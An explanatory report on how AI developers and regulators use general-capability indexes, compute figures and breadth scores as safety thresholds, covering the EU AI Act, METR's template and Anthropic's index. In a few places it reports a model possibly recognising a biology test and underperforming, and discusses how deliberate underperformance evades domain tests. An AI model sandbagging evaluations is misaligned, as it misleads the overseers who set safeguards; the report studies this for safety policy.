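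The table also shows why scores from different cards shouldn't be compared directly. Mythos 5's score fell 1.8 points between June and September although the model hadn't changed, because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds data. Comparing the June score for Mythos 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 gives a gain of 0.7 points, whereas the September card gives 2.5. A rule that triggered safeguards at a fixed score, say 161, would have applied to Mythos 5 in June but not in September.

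### Model 2

The August risk report described a model that the index seems to underrate. Anthropic calls it Model 2, uses it internally and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) describes it as more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, says Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, but scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

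This test is almost certainly CoBench, which the September system card describes. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from some past date. The model has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the cause they found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff completely would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. Mythos 5 scored 34.7 points below this threshold and Model 2 scored 22.2 points below it. Model 2 therefore closed more than a third of the gap, while its gain on the index was one that would normally take little more than a month.

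The lead of 1.5 points is smaller than the 1.8 points that Mythos 5 lost when Anthropic refitted the index. The lead could still be meaningful, because a refit may move all the top models together and preserve the gaps between them. But a gap this small, with intervals this wide, would not have prompted anyone to look more closely.

One explanation, which thezvi suggests, is that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the general skills that many benchmarks test. Its small lead on an index built from hundreds of benchmarks would then be accurate, since its general level had hardly risen. The index would still be the wrong measure for this threshold, because Model 2 improved most at AI research. Alternatively, the index may have too few hard benchmarks to register the improvement.

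CoBench is also an imperfect guide. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on the June index but 4.5 percentage points lower on CoBench. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic thinks the score may be lower because Mythos 5.1 tends to carry out shorter investigations. CoBench tests whether a model can find the cause of a known fault, but research also involves choosing what to investigate. METR found Mythos 5.1 particularly strong on a task with a clear score and constant feedback but below expert level on open-ended research.

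Mythos Preview is a second case where one field moved differently from the average. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Point Estimate, using a different set of cyber tests, had put the lead at less than a month, so a domain index depends on the choice of tests as much as a general index does.

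### Google's index and OpenAI's yardstick

Google DeepMind's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon included results from the company's General Capability Index. The index reportedly combines results from 123 models on 92 benchmarks and rises by about 0.1 points a month. Argon scored about 3.3, above the trend. The index and the AECI use different scales, so leads on the two can be compared only if they are expressed in months. For example, if Argon was 0.3 points above the trend, it was about three months ahead.

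Google's explanation resembles Anthropic's first reason. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress and attributed Argon's score to more computing power and organisational investment. Computing power can be measured, so Google could publish the amounts and let others check whether they account for the gain. Google also reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of its production code. This shows that the work was far from fully automated, but it is weaker evidence that progress had not sped up, because engineers who steer most changes might still complete several times as many as before.

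Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published at the end of November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be true, since Google had released more Gemini 4 models after Argon, and AI can be a major factor in progress that would otherwise have slowed down. But if AI's contribution has grown since October, the Argon result is already outdated evidence of Google's current pace.

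OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a threshold based on pace. One of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement is by bringing about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The framework gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation. The example is concrete, but someone still has to judge whether a new model is as far ahead of its predecessor as o3 was of o1. An index could provide that comparison, although its accuracy would depend on whether equal steps on the index represent equal progress.

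### Evidence for a threshold

Anthropic and Google use their indexes as evidence, but neither has set a particular score as a threshold. The thresholds in Google's framework are capability levels in separate risk areas. Anthropic's threshold is closer to an index because its acceleration case refers to the pace of AI capabilities as a whole, and a slope ratio is a natural way to measure that pace. But the threshold also requires AI to account for much of the speedup, which benchmark scores cannot establish.

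The index has not decided either of the two most important cases. In April, it showed a bend that could have meant more than a doubling, but Anthropic discounted it on other grounds. In September, Anthropic saw no further acceleration in the index, but ten weeks later it announced that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected of future models. The index lags by several months, so it can do little to support or refute such a forecast.

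Anthropic's most consequential decision about Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release, mainly because of its hacking skills. The index did not factor into this decision, and Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

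## Generality as a trigger in law and early screening

EU law places duties on companies because their AI models are general-purpose, although no company has tied safeguards to a general-capability score. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU must document how it built and tested the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

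In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) say the legal category began with this law. They looked at the EU and nineteen countries without a leading AI developer, and found that three quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI.

### From "significant generality" to a number

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other products. The definition mentions both breadth ("a wide range") and depth ("competently"), but does not list the tasks or set a required level of performance.

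The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, are slightly more specific. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts. Under Recital 111, which concerns the most advanced models, the thresholds and benchmarks that regulators use should be "strong predictors of generality", as well as of capabilities and risk.

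The Commission had to turn this into a rule that a small company could apply. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, it called a precise list of capabilities and tasks infeasible and chose two simpler signs. A model should normally count as general-purpose if

- its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and
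- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range but can produce many kinds of content.

For a typical language model, developers can estimate training compute from

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The Commission meant 10^23 to match a model with about a billion parameters and a lot of data. But its own examples show that the new figure and Recital 98 can disagree:

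| Commission's example | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | At least a billion parameters? | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.75 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Model D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had built them purely for research. That is a sensible reason to leave those models out of a market regulation, but it is unrelated to how many tasks they could do.

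### Exceptions for narrow models

The number only creates an expectation, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and one below it is general-purpose if it turns out to be broad. The European Commission illustrates this with imaginary models, including these, each trained with 10^24 operations:

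| Model | Meets both signs? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied web text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcriber | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
| Music generator that sings lyrics | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
| Chess or video-game player | No | No |
| Weather model | No | No |

The transcriber and the language model have the same training compute and both produce text, so the only way to classify them differently is to judge how broad their abilities are. The guidelines include no method for doing this. A company could count transcription as one task or count each language as a separate task. The framework by Burden and colleagues, which has four cognitive domains, could provide a test, and the Commission has left open the option of using benchmarks later. For now, it decides hard cases individually. Its guidelines are not binding,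 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Whether a model falls into this category depends mainly on its level of capability. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

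A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which may be before training ends. The provider can use actual or forecast benchmark scores to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has the burden of proof. It can't avoid classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

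The definition refers to "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects the level it requires to rise with the frontier, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As ordinary models grow, the presumption will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 compute threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. An internal document from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for designating individual models (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities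 for AI Act implementation*, 2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI but leaving the definition of a general-purpose model and the 10^25 presumption unchanged. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for these models.

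### Why regulators use compute, and where it fails

Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number. Its greatest advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to benchmark. The company has to reserve its processors in advance, and it can multiply their number, speed, running time and average utilisation. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define advanced AI by its capabilities but acknowledge that imperfect proxies like compute are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

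The most worrying failure is missing a small but capable model. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate doubled progress. A level of ability that took 10^25 operations to reach would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, well below the presumption. Distillation widens the gap between a model's ability and its counted compute. If a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model and then 10^24 to train a small one on its answers, the small model's total is 10^24, because the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. Generating private training data does count, including any answers the company throws away. In the experiment by Burden and colleagues, a small distilled model outscored GPT-4o.

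Narrow models with large training runs, like the transcriber, are a smaller problem because their developers have a strong incentive to ask for an exception and can usually show that the model does only one thing. Nobody has the same incentive to tell a regulator that a model below the threshold is unexpectedly broad. Regulators will therefore correct false alarms much more readily than misses, which seems backwards for a safety measure.

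Compute thresholds can also miss compute spent after the main training run. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules focused on pre-training, the initial run on a large body of data, while reinforcement learning and test-time compute have since become more important. Test-time compute is what a model uses while answering, for example to reason for longer. The EU's 10^25 figure covers reinforcement learning, since it changes the model's parameters, but not test-time compute. Yet with the same training compute, Gemini 4 Carbon did far worse on the mathematical and rule-following tasks in Humanity's First Exam when it reasoned less.

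Other companies can also add abilities by training an existing model further. Under the guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, or 33 times the amount at which a new language model counts as general-purpose. A modification using far less compute could teach the model a dangerous specialty. The high limit spares thousands of businesses that make harmless adjustments, but it relies on the amount of extra training being a good guide to the change in ability.

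Legislators also disagree about where to set the compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues note that California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU would presume that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, but the same model would not be a frontier model in California.

### A cheap test before a costly one

A developer can avoid many of these problems by testing the finished model, but thorough tests for dangerous abilities are expensive. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, therefore has two stages. In the first, the company runs inexpensive benchmarks. It can skip the more intensive hazard tests as long as three conditions hold:

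1. The model is below a general-capability threshold, set conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
2. It is below separate "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

METR leaves the threshold scores blank for each company to fill in, but it provides reference scores, including these:

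| Test | Used for | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, school and university subjects | General capability | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | General capability | GPT-4o 39.0%, o1 42.6% |
| MATH, competition problems | General capability | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| HumanEval, short programs | General capability | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| ProtocolQA, laboratory procedures | Weapons | GPT-4o 57.4%, human expert 79% |
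| BioLP-Bench, laboratory protocols | Weapons | GPT-4o 20%, average expert 38.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | AI research | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

A model triggers the second stage if it reaches the threshold on any one benchmark. Suppose a company sets its general thresholds at 75% for MMLU, 25% for SimpleQA, 65% for MATH and 80% for HumanEval. A model that scores 60%, 10%, 70% and 75% averages about 54%, below the average threshold of 61%, but its MATH score still triggers the hazard tests. An index could miss this specialized model, and so could the staged method by Hobbhahn and colleagues.

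In the second stage, the company identifies tasks that a model would have to be able to do to be dangerous, and tests whether the model reliably fails them. It must try as hard to make the model succeed as a criminal with a stolen copy might, by training it further and giving it the best available tools. If the company can't rule out a dangerous ability, it must put the matching safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can. It repeats the assessment at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed. It must also stop developing more capable models if, within four weeks of starting an assessment, it can't confirm that its security is adequate.

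The design assumes that a model weak on ordinary benchmarks is very unlikely to be dangerous. This is a much safer assumption than the reverse, that a strong model must be dangerous, because a high score only leads to more testing. METR applies the same reasoning to the second stage, where a company may sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability because it is generally no more capable than a model that has already been tested.

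The example thresholds are now too old to save much work. By late 2026, most serious new language models probably exceed at least one of the early-2024 scores, so nearly every company would go straight to the hazard tests. METR allows for updates, and a good reason to raise the thresholds would be that thorough tests of a stronger reference model had found no dangerous abilities. Raising them simply because the frontier has moved would be a mistake, since a model doesn't become safer when its competitors improve. Even with good reasons, the thresholds can't keep rising indefinitely, because developers can no longer rule out dangerous abilities in their best models.

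### Defining the frontier by benchmark scores

Benchmarks can also determine which companies face the closest scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if it outperforms all other models that have been widely used for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. Brundage and colleagues, who propose independent audits of leading developers, apply the term to any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks.

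They consider the inclusion of systems the main difference. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, such as an interface. Tools and scaffolds can greatly improve results, so a company might have a frontier system built on a model that would not qualify by itself. The Forum's definition is also broader because a general-purpose model with ordinary benchmark scores could qualify through an exceptional result on a cyber or biology test.

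Both definitions shift over time. Suppose the best model scores 165 on some index and the best one a year ago scored 150. A model at 155 is within a year of the frontier. If progress had been slower and last year's best had scored 162, the same model would be more than a year behind. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. Competitors might then catch up and raise that number again, but a model's status would still depend on other companies' progress as well as its own abilities.

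They also admit that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area "despite scoring poorly on general capability benchmarks". Their definition excludes such systems, though they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would be enough. METR's template already works this way, since special training on biological data triggers hazard tests regardless of the model's general scores. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no equivalent. A model that designs proteins but does little else is not general-purpose, so neither the 10^25 presumption nor the Commission's power to designate models applies to it, even if its designs are dangerous.

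## Whether a breadth scale would make thresholds more robust

The EU's exemption for narrow models shows that breadth can weaken a safety rule as well as strengthen it, depending on how the rule uses it.

A robust threshold misses few dangerous models and raises few false alarms. Developers can't easily avoid it by manipulating results, and it flags the same models when testers swap one reasonable set of tests for another. The first two aims conflict, since a lower cut-off flags more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Missing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be far worse than a few weeks of unnecessary testing, so a safety rule should allow quite a lot of false alarms. But a rule that flags every new model doesn't help anyone decide which ones need attention first.

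*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also calls for quantitative thresholds, so that developers can tell when they are getting close to one. It finds that many existing thresholds are only weakly linked to evidence. The cyber threshold from Magic, an AI coding company, is one of the few with a number. It mentions a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws. A breadth scale would also supply a number, but that number would be useful only if it rose and fell with the danger.

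### Two models under four rules

Suppose testers score models in biology, hacking, planning and persuasion on a scale like ADeLe's. A biology specialist scores 6, 1, 1 and 1, and an all-rounder scores 4 in everything. Suppose also that both are dangerous, the specialist because it can solve the hardest scientific problems for a team of weapons experts, and the all-rounder because it can run an extortion campaign by itself, which takes level 4 in hacking, planning and persuasion.

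The existing rule requires safeguards if a model reaches 5 in any domain, so it flags the specialist and misses the all-rounder. Now the testers add a breadth score and call a model broad if it reaches 3 in at least three of the four domains. The all-rounder reaches 3 in all four, the specialist in only one. A framework could use this score in four ways:

| Rule | How it works | Specialist | All-rounder |
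|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | Broad models get further tests, and the domain threshold stays at 5 | Flagged | Tested further |
| Both required | Safeguards apply only to broad models that reach 5 in some domain | Missed | Missed |
| Breadth alone suffices | Safeguards apply to every broad model, and still to any model that reaches 5 in some domain | Flagged | Flagged |
| Wider margin | The domain threshold is 4 for broad models and 5 for others | Flagged | Flagged |

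Requiring both breadth and depth is the worst choice here, because it misses the specialist, which lacks breadth, as well as the all-rounder, which lacks depth. It does raise few false alarms. The EU's systemic-risk rules work roughly this way, since a model has to be general-purpose before its high-impact capabilities count.

If breadth alone is enough to trigger the safeguards, the rule flags both models, but it would also flag an all-rounder that could do no harm with its level-4 skills. Nearly all frontier models probably meet a breadth standard this low, so the safeguards would apply to nearly all of them. The rule flags the specialist only because it keeps the domain threshold, so a regulator who replaced the domain thresholds with the breadth score would miss that model.

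Extra testing will catch the all-rounder only if it covers the whole campaign. If testers give the model harder questions in each domain instead, it will score 4 again and pass. It would also be a mistake to use breadth to decide which models get any hazard tests, because the specialist would then never take the biology test. METR's two-stage template avoids this with separate low-effort tests for each hazard.

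The wider margin flags the all-rounder, but only just. A small measurement error could let it through, and so could a margin of half a point. A smoother version would lower the threshold in proportion to breadth:

threshold = 5 − m × (share of domains at level 3 or above)

With m = 1, the threshold is 4 for the all-rounder, 4.5 for a model that reaches level 3 in half the domains, and 4.75 for the specialist. One more domain moves the threshold by a quarter of a point instead of a whole point. But nobody has a principled way to choose m.

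The specialist would still look narrow if an average replaced the count. Its arithmetic mean is 2.25, compared with 4 for the all-rounder, and its geometric and harmonic means are even lower. But splitting biology into ten fields could make the specialist look broad, because one that scored 6 in all ten would reach level 3 in 10 of 13 domains.

### What breadth could add

Domain thresholds cover only the threats that somebody has thought of, and threats change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. By November, investigators had found a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A rise in breadth would be a sign that a model may have gained abilities the thresholds don't cover, but it wouldn't identify them, so developers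 could use it as little more than a reason to search. The two hacking cases are weak evidence for this argument, because several companies already had thresholds for cyberattacks. The change was in how much of the work the AI did, which a good cyber test could also measure.

Many harms require several skills. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. If an attack has three stages with chances of 90%, 90% and 10%, it succeeds about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Perfecting the two strong stages increases this only to 10%, but raising the weak one to 50% increases it to about 41%. A model that overcomes its last weakness can therefore become much more dangerous without improving at its best skill, and a test of that skill would not detect the change.

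However, breadth across irrelevant skills doesn't help an attacker. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, offers a more precise method. A threat can usually arise from several combinations of skills, each with its own minimum levels, and a model poses the threat if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. In the paper's example, one combination requires level 4 in hacking, planning and persuasion. Another requires level 6 in biology, with human experts doing the rest. A rule built on these two combinations would flag both models without a breadth score, and it would not flag a model with broad skills that was too weak at persuasion to carry out extortion.

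For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) similarly advises developers to consider the relevant abilities together, as a "constellation", because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. A breadth score is useful mainly for threats that nobody has worked out in advance, since requirement sets seem better for the rest.

It is also easier to underperform deliberately on a few biology questions than on hundreds of varied tasks. A developer would lose few customers over a low biology score, but many over low scores in programming and writing. Outsiders can also repeat public benchmarks on a released model, though not on one that a company only uses internally. How much protection a breadth scale gives depends on its formula. If two of the all-rounder's scores slip from 4 to 2.9 during testing, it stops counting as broad,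 whereas its average falls only to 3.45.

A general score can also help check domain results. In one series of trials by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied people's scores on biological protocols by 1.97, just short of a preset warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, although it scored 7 points higher on the company's general index. Anterola and colleagues point out that this could be noise from small trials, or that the newer model may have recognised the test and underperformed. Either possibility is a reason to recheck a domain result that falls while general ability rises.

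A breadth scale might also make companies easier to compare. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members used nearly the same criterion for their biological thresholds, which was whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to create a biological threat. But OpenAI compared this help with tools from 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available. They also had no agreed definition of "significant". The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. A general index would put all models on one scale if companies used the same benchmarks and settings, which Anthropic and Epoch AI do not. Since the benefit comes from sharing a test, companies could get it just as well by sharing a biology test.

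### Peaks, overlap and noise

Harm depends on particular abilities, and an average can hide them. The specialist averages 2.25, which is lower than a harmless model that scores 3 in everything. This seems to be a decisive objection to replacing domain thresholds with a breadth score, or to requiring a model to meet both before it is flagged. The objection doesn't apply to a rule that keeps the domain thresholds and uses breadth only to add tests or safeguards, because that rule still flags every model that the domain thresholds alone would flag.

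A harder objection to answer is that breadth adds little once testers know a model's general level. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. If a model had the same score in every domain, it would count as broad whenever that score was at least 3, so breadth would be a cruder measure of level. A yes-or-no test of breadth might give the same result for every frontier model.

The studies behind this objection compared general language models with each other, not with specialised systems such as protein models, and this partly answers it. Language models also differ in their strengths. The Claude models, for example, are unusually good at operating computers. A single breadth score discards these differences, which a capability profile would show. The objection therefore weakens the case for a breadth score more than the case for testing many abilities.

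Any cut-off is also unreliable for models close to it. Suppose a model's true level is exactly 3 in all four domains, and test errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The model has an even chance of scoring at least 3 in each domain, so its chance of doing so in at least three domains, and counting as broad, is 5 in 16, or 31%. A second round of tests could easily change the result. Averaging four tests halves the typical error if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause, such as a poor scaffold, don't cancel.

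The way testers turn results into a level matters too. ADeLe uses the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. Irregular suggests fixing a success rate in advance, for example 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the model drops to it. Take two models with a 50% level of 4, one whose success falls steeply as tasks get harder (a slope of 2 in the S-shaped curve) and one whose success falls gradually (a slope of 0.5). Their 10% levels are

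4 + ln 9 ÷ 2 = 5.1

4 + ln 9 ÷ 0.5 = 8.4

Two models that score the same under one convention score very differently under the other. The 10% level is more relevant if an attacker can safely try many times. Irregular acknowledges that any single number loses information, but considers one necessary for practical decisions. A wrong verdict matters little if breadth only triggers further tests, but much more if breadth alone determines whether safeguards apply.

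### Claude Mythos and the general trend

Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills were seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch's cyber index since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. These leads don't show whether one dangerous ability can get far ahead of general ability, because Epoch AI didn't compare hacking skills with general ability.

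Anthropic's general index allows a rough comparison. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off Anthropic's chart and calculated a baseline rise of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 in February 2025. Extending that baseline to April 2026 gives about 156. Mythos Preview scored 161, which is 5 points, or about three and a half months, ahead of the baseline. However, Claude Opus 4.5 was below the baseline, at 145 in November 2025. Starting from that score at the same rate gives 151 for April, which puts Mythos Preview 10 points, or about 7 months, ahead.

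The lead in general ability was therefore somewhere between half the cyber lead and all of it, and the interval for the cyber lead covers that whole range. These data don't show that hacking ability had moved ahead of all other abilities, but they also don't make the general index a substitute for cyber tests. Anthropic would have known from a lead of several months on that index that something had changed, but not that hacking was the reason to restrict access.

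Even a cyber index was too coarse for some purposes. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting known flaws, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding new ones on a fixed budget. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose in May to 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic's programme for securing software with the model included up to $100 million in credits, so higher spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real.

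### Specialised biological models

The gap between depth and breadth can be much larger in biology. Anterola and colleagues distinguish general language models, which mainly give people information, from biological design tools such as ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences for proteins with a given structure. A tool like this can't answer a legal question or write an email, so on most breadth scales it would score close to zero, or have no score because it couldn't take the tests. If it made a dangerous design easier to create, it would not trigger a breadth threshold.

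It is uncertain how dangerous these tools are. They help mainly with design, but making and using a weapon also involves physical stages such as production and delivery. Anterola and colleagues stress that none of the studies they cite demonstrates a complete weapons project, although they think the practical barriers are eroding. Specialised models are therefore good evidence that a low breadth score can't rule out danger, but they aren't good evidence that any existing tool is dangerous enough to cross a threshold.

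General and specialised models can also be combined. In the Virtual Lab project, general AI agents used three specialised protein-modelling programs to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and researchers tested them in the laboratory. If the invented all-rounder could use the specialist in the same way, its scores would be 6, 4, 4 and 4, and it would cross the biology threshold that it missed alone. A high breadth score is therefore a good reason to repeat the domain tests with the best specialised tools attached.

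### Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes legal requirements based on breadth together with two other properties. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. It calls a system strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, does tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at its best tasks. The risk tier is the number of these properties that the system has, with a separate top tier for computing power:

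| Tier | Trigger | Requirement before deployment | Institute's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | None | |
| 1 | Strong in one | Safety audits | AlphaFold, GPT-3 |
| 2 | Strong in two | Approved numerical limit on the risk of major harm | OpenAI's o3 |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Formal proof that the system meets safety specifications | |
| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit | |

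Including autonomy is sensible, because a broad chatbot that only answers questions is easier to control than a broad system that acts by itself for days. But counting properties treats them as interchangeable. AlphaFold is in Tier 1 because it is expert but narrow, and GPT-3 because it was broad but not very competent. The hypothetical biology specialist would also be in Tier 1, and its developer would face no requirements during training. An exception that moved certain specialties, such as virology, to a higher tier would fix this but would amount to a domain threshold.

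The definition of generality is also a problem. The institute considers MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in the same tier as o3. This is probably because the definition combines the range of things a system can do now with its ability to learn others.

Autonomy depends partly on how people set a system up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a capable agent can act with little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A developer might therefore argue that changing one setting moves a model from Tier 3 to Tier 2, even though a user or someone who stole the model could change it back. Regulators could rule out this argument by assessing what a model can do with its restrictions removed.

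By late 2026, the best models are probably strong, or close to strong, in all three properties. Their developers would have to prove mathematically that the systems were controllable, including that they would never resist being switched off. The institute thought in 2025 that AI might soon make such proofs possible. Until someone can produce one for a frontier model, Tier 3 is effectively a ban. That may be a defensible policy, but it depends on judging how dangerous these models are as a group, and a breadth score wouldn't help to distinguish between them.

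### A common floor for all companies

Anterola and colleagues want companies to adopt common minimum thresholds, with shared tests, but remain free to set stricter thresholds. They looked for these minimum thresholds in hacking, biology and AI research.

For hacking, the lowest floor would apply once a model could complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, at least some of the time. Each attempt would be limited to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and a later evaluation raised Mythos Preview's count from three to six. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for it to trigger. A shared floor would have flagged both models without a breadth score.

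However, a single lucky attempt can still satisfy the rule, which is meant to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the proposed Clopper–Pearson method, that is true whenever a model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.25%. Requiring a lower end of at least 5% would solve this, but GPT-5.5 would no longer pass, with 2.5%. Mythos Preview would still pass easily, with 26%.

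In biology, Anterola and colleagues found no usable floor. The companies use similar wording for weapons that already exist, but no single test combines coverage of all the stages of an attack, room to register further improvement, and support from several organisations. A general index would not fill this gap, because it contains no information about the practical laboratory skills that currently limit attackers.

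For AI research, they do use a general index. Their floor applies if AI progresses at least five times as fast as the baseline for at least three months. They chose these figures to reconcile OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. Doubling the pace for a year produces (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress, and so does a fivefold pace for three months, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Mythos Preview's gain since Opus 4.5 equals 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline. To reach five times the baseline, it would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161.

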